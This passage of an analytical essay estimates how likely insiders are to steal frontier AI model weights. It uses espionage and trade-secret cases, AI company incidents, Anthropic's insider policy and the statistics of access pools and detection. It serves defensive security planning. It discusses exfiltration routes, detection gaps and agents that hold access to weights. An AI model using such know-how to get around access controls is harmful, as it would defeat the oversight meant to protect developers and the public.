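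A court convicted the former Twitter employee Abouammo in 2022 of giving the Saudi royal family personal information about dissidents and sentenced him to more than three years in prison. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence. Raymond's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned a separate conviction for obstructing the FBI's investigation, because prosecutors had tried him in California for falsifying an invoice at his home in Seattle. The ruling did not clear him of passing on the data.

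The rate at Twitter depends on how many staff could see users' data, a number not known here. If 500 people had that access for two years, two recruits would be a rate of 1 in 500 a year. With 2,000 people, it would be 1 in 2,000. Both rates are far above 1 in 23,000, but Twitter, like Los Alamos, is used as an example only because someone succeeded there.

### Bribes at Coinbase's support desks

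Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, outsourced some of its customer support to a company called TaskUs. Criminals paid support agents for customers' details, then used those details to impersonate Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their money. They stole data on more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase put the cost at $180 million to $400 million, according to Fortune (2025). Coinbase said the thefts began in December 2024, but customers' lawyers allege in a lawsuit that Ashita Mishra, who worked at a TaskUs centre in Indore, India, began stealing data in September 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

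The number of agents the criminals approached isn't public, and the figures for how many they bribed are unreliable. Coinlive's *TaskUs Employee Accused Of Selling Coinbase Customer Data For Hundreds Of Thousands* reports the complaint's claims that Mishra recruited colleagues, that insiders received at least $500,000 in total, and that TaskUs dismissed about 300 people in January 2025. Those 300 can't all be counted as bribed, because they allegedly included human resources staff who were investigating the breach.

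The alleged payments are also hard to reconcile. Mishra allegedly photographed up to 200 records a day and received $200 for each. At 200 records a day, she alone would have earned the $500,000 total in 13 days. Yet $500,000 is only about $7 for each of the 69,000 customers. Either the total was much higher or the criminals paid $200 for only a small fraction of the records.

Even so, bribery at these desks was probably much more common than theft among software developers. If 3,000 agents worked there and 30 took money, the rate would be 1 in 100, more than 200 times the rate of software suits. But if Mishra brought many of them into the scheme herself, the 30 should count as far fewer independent cases.

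Customer data is also much easier to steal and sell than weights. A support agent needs only a phone to photograph records on a screen, can sell them one at a time, and can find buyers among ordinary criminals. Someone selling weights has to move terabytes past the company's controls and find a buyer with the computers to run the model. TaskUs hired its agents in places where wages are low, so a modest bribe could be worth far more to them than to an AI engineer.

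### North Korean workers under false names

North Korean technology workers have taken remote jobs at American companies by pretending to live in the United States. A worker applies under a stolen or borrowed identity, and the company sends a laptop to an American address. An accomplice there keeps the laptop running so that the worker appears to be logging in from that address. The Justice Department says the North Korean government uses the wages to help fund its weapons programmes.

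One group of accomplices used the stolen identities of at least 80 people to get remote IT workers into more than 100 US companies, and brought in more than $5 million (Justice Department, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*). Two other men, running separate schemes, reached almost 70 companies and earned North Korea $1.2 million (CyberScoop, *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*). The Justice Department announced that they were the seventh and eighth Americans sentenced within five months for hosting laptops for North Korean IT workers.

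These prosecutions probably cover only a small part of the problem. Fortune (2025) estimates that North Korea takes up to $600 million a year from US and European companies, nearly a hundred times the combined $6.2 million from those cases. The first group earned about $50,000 per company. At that rate, $600 million would require 12,000 placements a year. If US and European companies employ 10 million technology workers, again a guess, that is about one placement for every 800 workers. The number of people involved could be much smaller, because one worker may hold several jobs and $600 million is an upper estimate.

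1 in 800 is the wrong value of p for people with access to weights, because workers using false identities choose jobs they can do remotely, and many seem to want only the salary. Like agents placed by a foreign service, they also add risk with each hire rather than with each year of access. If one new remote hire in 1,000 is using a false identity and a company gives 50 new remote hires access in a year, the chance of admitting at least one such worker is about 5%. Meeting every new hire in person before granting access would remove most of that risk at little cost.

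### Why the court records are a poor sample

Companies often keep thefts to themselves because, according to Bloomberg Law, they fear that reporting one would bring bad publicity and further thefts. Almeling and colleagues note that some thefts never cause a dispute, some disputes never reach court, and many suits end without a written decision. Court records therefore undercount thefts and need the same kind of correction as the known spy cases.

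Prosecutors then choose among the thefts they hear about. Trade secret cases take a lot of work and technical knowledge, and the victim can usually sue for itself, so many offices don't bring them. By 2012, fewer than 45% of the federal districts had brought a single case under the Act. Northern California had brought 24, while Western Washington, which includes Seattle and the headquarters of Microsoft and Amazon, had brought one. The rate of theft surely doesn't differ that much between the two districts.

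The records also depend on whom investigators choose to investigate. Kim found that people of Chinese descent made up 16% of defendants until 2008 and the majority from 2009. China may have begun stealing more, or investigators may have begun looking harder at people with Chinese names. In Kim's newer data, 26% of defendants with Asian names were not convicted of a serious offence, while the figure for those with Western names is still 11%. *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, adds that the share prices of alleged victims reacted much less when the defendants were of Chinese descent, as one would expect if prosecutors brought weaker or less important cases against these defendants.

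False accusations have little effect on the estimate of p. Even if every defendant who was not convicted of a serious offense was innocent, removing them would lower Kim's count by less than a fifth. Unreported thefts and the choice of workforce affect the estimate far more.

### A range for company staff

The most useful starting point for estimating p is the figure of 1 in 23,000 for suits over software. It has to be lowered because many of the accused were only taking their work to a new job and would never have stolen weights, and raised because many thefts never lead to a suit.

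For a low estimate, suppose that companies sue over every theft and that only a tenth of the accused resemble people who would steal weights, which is roughly the official share of criminal cases that involve foreign governments. Then p, the yearly chance that a given person is compromised, is about 1 in 230,000. For a high estimate, suppose that all of the accused count but that only one theft in ten leads to a suit. Then p is about 1 in 2,300. If 100 people can reach the weights, the yearly chance of at least one compromised insider is between 0.04% and 4%, and if 1,000 can, it is between 0.4% and 35%.

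This range falls inside the one for espionage, which runs from about 1 in 1.4 million among American clearance holders to 1 in 800 among technical staff at Los Alamos. Its middle is close to the earlier rough estimate of 1 in 24,000 for AI staff, but both depend on guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the match may be a coincidence. The low end for companies is about six times the known rate among clearance holders, which fits companies' weaker vetting and the lighter punishments. The high end, 1 in 2,300, is about a third of the Los Alamos rate. An AI company could have a p above 1 in 2,300 if a state were determined to get one particular secret from it, a threat that ordinary software companies rarely face.

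## What the thefts and leaks at AI companies show

A jury has convicted one former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets, and prosecutors or employers have since accused several other people at technology companies. In two other cases, people outside the company that trained a model leaked its weights. All these cases are closer to the theft of frontier weights than anything in the records of spies or software engineers, but there are too few to estimate a rate. No one has shown that any of them involved an employee copying the weights of a model their own company developed.

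### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on Google's AI supercomputers, began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022, three years after he joined the company, and continued for about a year. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 pages on Google's custom AI chips, the systems around them and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The files would help a rival build a machine for training models, but they don't include a trained model.

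Ding wanted the files for a business. By about June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and the next year he was running his own company, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

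CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms* reports that Google found the uploads only after learning that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. This was in late 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload. By then he had told his manager he was leaving and had booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google told the FBI within days, according to The Wire China, and agents searched his home in January 2024. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official, told the magazine that other thieves behave in similar ways but "not quite as blatantly". Someone who took the same files without publicly claiming to run a company would have had a much better chance of not being caught.

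Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later raised this to 14 counts, seven of them for economic espionage, and a jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The number of counts changed twice with little change in the underlying conduct, so anyone tallying such cases should count incidents rather than charges.

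The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while uploading the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai only in late 2023, months after the uploads ended. In the same ruling Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On this evidence Ding belongs with the employees who take files to start or join a competitor rather than with the recruited spies.

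On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*) and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint puts the additional fine at $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

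A sentence of less than a year is a weak deterrent compared with what a foreign buyer might pay for weights. Ding's lawyers argued that the real punishment was the end of his career and possible deportation. Those losses would deter an engineer who plans to stay in the United States much more than one who has already booked a one-way flight out.

### The 160,000 people who could open the files

Ding's is the only one of these cases with a published figure for how many people had access. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They had a reason to stress a large number, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Prosecutors said that Ding had abused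 "privileged access". Both sides could be right, since some of the files may have been open to nearly everyone and others only to people in jobs like his.

If 160,000 people could have taken the documents in each of the four years from 2022 to 2025, that is 640,000 person-years. With one known thief in that time, the rate is 1 in 640,000 a year. At 1 in 23,000, the rate at which companies sue software developers, Google would have had about 28 thieves.

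Google may have missed some thefts and settled others quietly, but most of the gap probably exists because few of the 160,000 could have used a description of how Google's chips communicate. If 5,000 of them had the skills and contacts to turn the documents into a business, the rate is 1 in 20,000, close to the figure for software suits. The 5,000 is a guess, so the match doesn't confirm either rate. But counting everyone with nominal access can easily make employees look more trustworthy than they are.

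If Google had cut access from 160,000 people to the few thousand who needed the documents, Ding could still have reached the ones about his own work. He would have lost access to the others, which might have been enough to spoil his pitch to investors. Restricting access to model weights offers little of this partial benefit, because one set of files holds nearly everything.

### Accusations involving Iran and xAI

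In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted three engineers on charges of stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. Prosecutors say some of the secrets ended up in Iran. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* names the engineers as Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali. The charges have yet to be tested in court.

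Samaneh was a hardware engineer at Google, and Soroor had been an intern there. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that the Google secrets concern the Tensor processor in Pixel phones. That is a different product from the Tensor Processing Units in Ding's files, so the case involves an AI company but not AI models.

Prosecutors say Samaneh moved hundreds of files to an outside messaging platform, into channels named after the three defendants. JNS's *Grand jury indicts three Silicon Valley engineers in alleged trade secrets theft* reports that Google flagged suspicious activity in August 2023 and cut off her access. That December, on the eve of a trip to Iran, she allegedly photographed secrets on the screen of her husband's work computer, which belonged to another company. If so, Google's action did not protect that company.

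Khosravi had applied to Google several times without getting a job. If the allegations are true, rejecting him did not keep Google's files from his family. Any estimate of p should count the three defendants as one event, as it would a spy ring.

Someone could realistically steal a chip design by photographing it, but not a model's weights. If each picture captured 5,000 characters, a terabyte of weights would take about 200 million pictures.

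xAI's dispute with Xuechen Li is closer to an ordinary lawsuit over a departing employee. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential information about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI. This is only xAI's account in a civil suit, and it describes a person taking material to a new employer, with no foreign government involved.

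### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to intercepting conversations, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. He previously worked at Meta, according to his LinkedIn profile, cited in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

The criminal complaint says that on September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted, and OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Hindustan Times'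 *‘No spy story’* reports that OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI and dismissed him. Agents arrested him on October 9.

Prosecutors at first suggested a foreign connection, saying in a court filing that Alfozan was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also said he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, and that his wife and baby had left the country on tickets bought by a Saudi military official. They left open whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. His lawyers replied that he was seeking US citizenship and had an interview for it on November 6. Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody as a flight risk, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

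By November the prosecutors had changed their position, telling the court that they knew of no evidence that the engineer had spied, worked for a foreign government or taken trade secrets. On November 24 Tse ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

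At the same hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier statement, because an engineer can have his employer's secrets on a computer without having stolen them. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, said he expected most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory". The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

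OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had taken model weights. A microphone in a conference room could not have copied them, but it might reveal who controls access to them. In the bribery game, knowing this helped the spy more than a change in the size of the team did.

If the prosecutors are right, everybody who could walk into the room could have made this recording, not just the handful invited to the executives' meetings. If they are wrong, Alfozan is not a compromised insider and does not belong in an estimate of p.

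### Two models that escaped through outsiders

Weights have leaked after companies shared them. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later somebody posted the weights where anyone could download them. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models.

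Neither company has published how many people could reach the files. But the LLaMA leak came so quickly that almost any plausible number gives a very high leak rate per person. If 1,000 researchers had held the weights for one week, that would be about 19 person-years of access. One leak in 19 person-years is roughly a 5% yearly chance per person, which is 50 times the highest rate used in the tables so far for people with access to weights.

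That rate is a poor guide to staff at a frontier company. The researchers who had LLaMA hadn't signed up to guard a secret, many academics think models ought to be open, and a leaker could see posting the weights as sharing. A yearly rate also describes the risk badly. Anyone inclined to post the weights could do so on the first day, so the risk came with each approval, as it does with placed agents and hires under false names. One leak per 1,000 approvals fits what happened better than 5% a year, though it sounds less alarming.

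The person who leaked Mistral's model worked for a customer, so a count of Mistral's staff would not have included them. If a developer gives its weights to ten customers and 50 people at each can open the files, 500 more people can reach the weights, even if the developer hires no one. The developer did not choose those people and may not know their names. The leaked file was a smaller, compressed copy of the model, which supports RAND's advice to plan for the theft of such copies.

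Both leaks became widely known because the leakers published the weights. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a copy would keep it secret, and the theft could easily go unnoticed. Most known thefts and leaks of weights will therefore be public releases, even if secret thefts are more common.

### Do cases rise with the number of people?

The table lists each case with the size of the organisation and the number of people who could have reached what was taken. The sizes of OpenAI and xAI are assumed round numbers.

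| Case | Organisation's size | People who could reach the material | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | At least 160,000 | Over 160,000 for many files, say his lawyers | No |
| Ghandali and Khosravi, Google and others, 2023 (alleged) | At least 160,000 at Google | Not public | No |
| Li, xAI, 2025 (alleged) | 1,000 (assumed) | Not public | No public sign of it |
| Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | 5,000 (assumed) | Anyone who could enter the room | OpenAI had no indication of it |
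| LLaMA, Meta, 2023 | Not relevant, as outsiders had access | Approved researchers, number not public | Yes |
| Mistral model, 2024 | Not relevant, as outsiders had access | Staff of early customers, number not public | Yes |

Three of these cases involve AI secrets and a company's own employee, one each at Google, xAI and OpenAI. If the risk were proportional to headcount, nearly all such cases should come from Google, which on these figures has more than 96% of the three companies' employees. The chance that at least two of the three cases would come from the smaller companies would then be about 0.4%.

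That result counts mainly against headcount as a measure of access. Most of Google's staff sell advertising, maintain maps or do other work far from frontier AI, whereas a large share of the people at OpenAI and xAI work on it or close to it. If 10,000 people at Google are in a comparable position, the chance that at least two of the three cases would come from the smaller companies is 32%, which is unremarkable. A court may also reject the accusations against Alfozan or Li, and dropping either case would leave two, too few for any such test.

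AI companies have grown quickly, but there is no sign that cases have become more frequent. The conduct took place in 2022 and 2023 in three of the six cases (Ding, LLaMA and the Google phone chips), in early 2024 in one, and in 2025 and 2026 in two.

That is also weak evidence. Suppose the number of people with access tripled between 2022–23 and 2025–26, and the risk rose in proportion. One would then expect three or four of the five cases in those two periods to be recent, but chance alone would produce two or fewer recent cases about one time in ten. Recent thefts have also had less time to become public. Prosecutors charged Ding 22 months after his first upload, and the Ghandali indictment came two and a half years after Google flagged the activity. With similar delays, a theft that began in mid-2025 might become public in 2027 or 2028.

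### What changes along with headcount

Even a clear rise in cases would be hard to attribute to bigger access pools. The number of cases that the public should expect to hear about is:

expected public cases = n × p × T × d

Here d is the detection share, as before. Headcount affects n at most, and the other quantities have been moving too.

Investigators are pursuing these thefts harder. When the FBI arrested Alfozan, its director, Kash Patel, called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counter-intelligence priorities. Stricter enforcement might deter some thieves and so lower p, but it first brings more of them to court. If n and d both double while p stays the same, public cases quadruple. An analyst who plotted cases against headcount would wrongly conclude that each employee had become twice as likely to steal.

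The secrets have also become more valuable, so a state or a competitor has more reason to pay for a leading model's weights in 2026 than it had in 2022. This raised p, the chance that any one person with access is compromised, in the same years that n, the number of people with access, was growing. The two effects would look identical in a chart of cases over time.

Companies' detection has probably also improved, though these cases are poor evidence of it. Google took a year and a half to find Ding's uploads and OpenAI found the recorder in two days, but a recorder behind a television is easier to spot than one engineer's uploads among the work of thousands. The two Google cases make a better comparison. Google flagged Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023 but learned of Ding's months later, from his public appearance.

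A company that follows RAND's fixed limits on access can grow without letting more people reach its weights. Thefts of code, documents and conversations might then increase while the risk to the weights stayed the same. The risk to the weights could also rise without an increase in these other thefts if the company started giving the weights to customers, as Mistral did.

A proper test would need data from several companies on the number of people at each level of access and every theft the companies had found, including those they kept quiet. Collecting enough cases would still take a long time. If p is 1 in 10,000 per year, ten cases would require about 100,000 person-years, or 20 years at ten companies with 500 people each. By then, both the companies and their secrets would be very different.

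Counting recruitment approaches would be quicker. If one in 100 of the same 5,000 people reported an approach each year, the 50 annual reports would be enough to show within a few years whether people in larger pools receive more. This would test the claim that attackers can try only a limited number of targets, the point on which the argument for smaller pools and the argument about attackers' choices differ most. The count would not cover insiders who volunteer, and a company that trained its staff better to report approaches would seem to be under heavier attack.

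### What a clean record proves

Most companies can point to no known theft of weights at all. How much should that reassure them?

Suppose 500 people have had access for three years, which makes 1,500 person-years, and that any theft would have come to light. If p is the yearly chance that one person steals the weights, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^1,500. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

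(1 − p)^1,500 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/1,500 = 0.2%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Dividing 3 by the number of person-years to estimate this upper limit works for any large group with no events. If p were above 0.2%, the company would have had less than a 5% chance of going three years without a theft, so statisticians treat such values as implausible.

But 0.2% per person per year is a very high rate. In a pool of 500 people, it means an average of one theft a year and a 63% chance of at least one. Three years without a known theft therefore don't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that a company is more likely than not to lose its weights in the next twelve months, though they don't make such a high risk likely.

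Imperfect detection raises the limit further. If only a fraction d of thefts would be discovered, the rate of known thefts is dp, and the limit on p becomes 3/(d × person-years). When d is a quarter, the limit rises from 0.2% to 0.8%.

| People with access for three years, no known theft | Limit if every theft is found | Limit if a quarter are found | Limit if a tenth are found |
|---|---|---|---|
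| 100 | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.2% |

A small pool of people is safer but gives the weakest statistical reassurance. A company with 100 people can rule out much less about the risk each one poses than a company with 5,000, because it has observed fewer people.

These limits also cover only theft, and an insider may be compromised for years without stealing anything. If one compromise in ten leads to a successful theft, as in the earlier illustration, a theft rate of at most 0.2% a year is consistent with a compromise rate of up to 2% a year.

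The records of other groups are more informative than any company's clean record. The range for company staff was 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 2,300 a year. If those are treated as rates of theft, which overstates the evidence from a clean record, the chance of 1,500 person-years without a theft is 99% at the low rate and 52% at the high rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the high one a 34% chance, or 46% if only a quarter of thefts are detected. At the Los Alamos rate of 1 in 800, a clean record would have a 15% chance if every theft were detected and a 63% chance if a quarter were. A company that detects thefts poorly therefore can't rule out a rate that high.

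Pooling the records of several companies gives a tighter limit. Five companies with 500 people each would have 7,500 person-years after three years. If none of them had found a theft, the limit would be 1 in 2,500 with perfect detection, just below the high estimate for company staff, and 1 in 625 if only a quarter of thefts were detected. Companies have strong reasons to keep a theft of weights quiet, so outsiders would have to use a lower value of d than the companies themselves.

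A company's security team could estimate its own d by staging mock thefts, in which trusted employees try to remove a harmless file the size of the weights, and counting how many the monitoring staff catch. If they catch five out of 20, the estimate of d is 25%, although with so few trials the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Raising d from 25% to 75% would lower the limit from 0.8% to 0.27%, as much as tripling the number of person-years without a known theft would. The trials would overstate d if real thieves were more careful than the employees playing them, as a thief backed by a foreign intelligence service probably would be.

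## Who can reach the weights, and what one person can do alone

Every calculation so far has needed a value for n, the number of people who can reach the weights. A company might struggle to work out its own n, because people can also reach the files without permission. How much one of these people could do alone also varies. If copying the weights takes two people's consent, a single compromised insider may be unable to steal them, and the risk of theft then grows roughly with the square of n instead of in proportion to n.

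### Who belongs in the count

A company can easily list the employees who have permission to read or copy the weights. The administrators who run the machines and manage the accounts may not be on that list, but any of them who can add names to it can add their own. Engineers who write the software that loads a model onto its processors can also reach the weights through their code, even if they don't have permission to open the files.

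AI developers also rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff have physical access to the machines. Encryption may stop these staff from reading the weights, so whether they count among the people who can reach the weights depends on how well the hardware protects its contents.

AI agents make it even harder to count the people who can reach the weights. Delaney and colleagues note that the models a company uses internally often have access to its training systems and model weights. An engineer without permission to open the weights may therefore be able to direct an agent that has it.

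The official list can also be wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the flaw had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic closed it the day it found out. Nobody took any weights, and being able to use a model gives someone far less than having a copy of it. But a count of the people assigned to Mythos Preview would have missed these contractors.

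One way to combine these groups is to weight each one by the chance that a compromised member would succeed in taking the model weights. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Group | People | Chance that a compromised member succeeds | People × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to copy the weights | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Administrators | 160 | 25% | 40 |
| Cloud provider's data-centre staff | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
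| Total | 2,200 | | 80 |

If p is 1 in 10,000 for everybody, the yearly risk of theft is about 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%. A company that counted only the 40 people with permission would estimate the risk at a quarter of that. If it counted all 2,200 people and assumed each was as dangerous as the 40, it would estimate about 10%.

Temporary access also makes it unclear how many people to count. Suppose 300 engineers may request access and each holds it for five of the year's 250 working days. On a typical day six people have access, and the company could truthfully report either number. Insider risk depends on the 300, because a compromised engineer can wait for a good excuse to request access. The daily figure of six matters more when a hacker has taken over somebody's account and needs to act that day.

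### What the companies publish

We know of no published count of the people who can reach the weights at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The companies' public statements describe their policies instead.

In late 2023 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the weights. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, so at most that many of its own staff could have had access, but that limit doesn't include people at its cloud providers. OpenAI had said that October that it didn't distribute the weights of its unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft, but it didn't say how many people at either company had access. Meta had promised to restrict its unreleased frontier weights to those "whose job function requires" access, which could mean 20 people or 2,000.

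Anthropic has published two other staff figures, but neither is the number of people who can reach the weights. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees in security and related work, and it now promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Some of the security staff may be able to reach the weights, because people who protect systems often need privileged access to them. Hiring more security staff could therefore increase the number of people with access, much as Sagan warned about extra guards at nuclear sites.

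### How Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions were built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which call for stricter protection as models become more dangerous. Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its weights.

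The May 2025 version, 2.2, is the clearest about insiders. Anthropic defines "sophisticated insider risk" as risk from an insider who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Risk from any other insider is "basic." The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so a junior engineer who can request temporary access counts as a sophisticated insider.

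The ASL-3 standard covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones or anyone a state has compromised, so it leaves out nearly everyone n is supposed to count. It also excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including those that compromise an insider.

The exclusion used to be narrower. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That wording did not exclude an engineer who decided independently to sell the weights, but the standard has not covered such an engineer since the change on May 14, 2025. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it seems a major change in how the standard treats people with access to the weights.

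Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that sophisticated insiders remained out of scope because stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

A company that puts insiders out of scope can still have controls on them. In October 2024 Anthropic set out plans to remove standing high-privilege access to the weights, grant temporary access with as few permissions as possible, and require both a written justification and another employee's approval. It also planned tools to let researchers work without accessing the weights. Anthropic called these plans non-binding but said many of its security measures were already in place.

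Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on July 8, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. Those protections were never meant to stop people with access, so Anthropic can meet this commitment without stopping them.

In the same version, Anthropic makes a much more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, to apply once AI can replace, or dramatically speed up, large teams of top researchers. By then, it argues, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would probably need controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this recommendation on its own. At that stage, it plans to log all critical development work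 and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, among other things.

### Are cloud providers' staff insiders?

In November 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argued that the company was probably violating its scaling policy. The policy's ASL-3 standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams. According to the post, weights are at most as secure as the cloud provider whose computers hold them, a corporate espionage team could exist inside that provider, and Anthropic was unlikely to be able to withstand one.

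An Anthropic employee replied that the May 2025 change had put this scenario out of scope. That is correct only if cloud staff count as insiders. The post's author thought they clearly didn't, because an insider is an employee or perhaps a contractor of Anthropic. He added that the definition refers to access to "systems that process model weights", not to the weights themselves. Read literally, it would include data-centre executives at Amazon or Google who have no permission to see the weights.

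The employee had thought a sophisticated insider meant someone with authorised access to the weights, and had asked around without finding out why the text was worded differently. On the employee's reading, the exclusion doesn't cover most cloud staff, so Anthropic's standard has to protect the weights from them. The employee had the impression that it did, but others at the company were responsible for judging that.

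The participants then argued about whether cloud staff could get the weights out. One described Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can read customers' data, and pointed to a favourable review by an outside security firm. The post's author replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of breaking it. He believed a mildly sophisticated team could extract the weights from a typical rack of machines, and that hundreds of outsiders, or perhaps only tens, had both the motive and the opportunity. Neither had test results from the racks that hold Anthropic's weights.

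Those results would matter more than the definition. In the earlier table, 2,000 data-centre staff, each with a 1% chance of success, added as much risk as the 40 people with permission. If the hardware reduced that chance to 1 in 10,000, the 2,000 together would add less risk than one person with permission.

### What developers could disclose

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers give regulators n, as approximate head counts, and the rules for deciding who gets each type of access. Access to the weights of retired models would count too if those models are still highly capable. This is sensible because a company may guard its newest model closely while leaving last year's on an old server. Developers would also report how many people can use versions with weaker safety filters.

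Other items bear on p. Developers would summarise their background checks for high-risk jobs, list breaches of security rules, malicious or not, and report how many employees their insider-risk staff had flagged. The number flagged would be a poor estimate of p, as with the military's reliability checks. Regulators would also learn whether sensitive operations need more than one person's authorisation, and whether employees who think a recruiter is targeting them can report it confidentially. Security testers would pose as an insider backed by an intelligence service.

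A developer would update this information every three months, or within 14 days of an event that overturned its earlier argument for safety. It would have to explain anything it left out. California and New York require reports on the risks of internal use, but both give developers a lot of discretion over the contents, so regulators would get these figures mainly from companies that chose to provide them.

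The proposal calls for counts of employees and contractors, so a developer could leave out its cloud providers' staff, who are at the centre of the LessWrong dispute. It would be better to ask how many people, whoever employs them, could obtain a copy of the weights without help.

Delaney and colleagues want the insider section kept confidential because details of monitoring could guide a thief. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but a weaker reason to withhold a rounded total of the people who can reach the weights. In the bribery game, the spy gained from knowing who was on the team, not from knowing its size. If a company published that total, outsiders could at least apply the basic formula to a real case.

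### Requiring a second person

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information. One way to do this without removing anyone's access is multi-person approval, which requires two or more people to consent to a sensitive action.

Suppose that stealing the weights takes two compromised people, one to request a copy and one to approve it. The chance that nobody in the pool is compromised is (1 − p)^n, as before. The chance that exactly one person is compromised is np(1 − p)^(n−1), because any of the n people could be the one, with chance p, while the other n − 1 stay loyal. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance of two or more:

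1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1)

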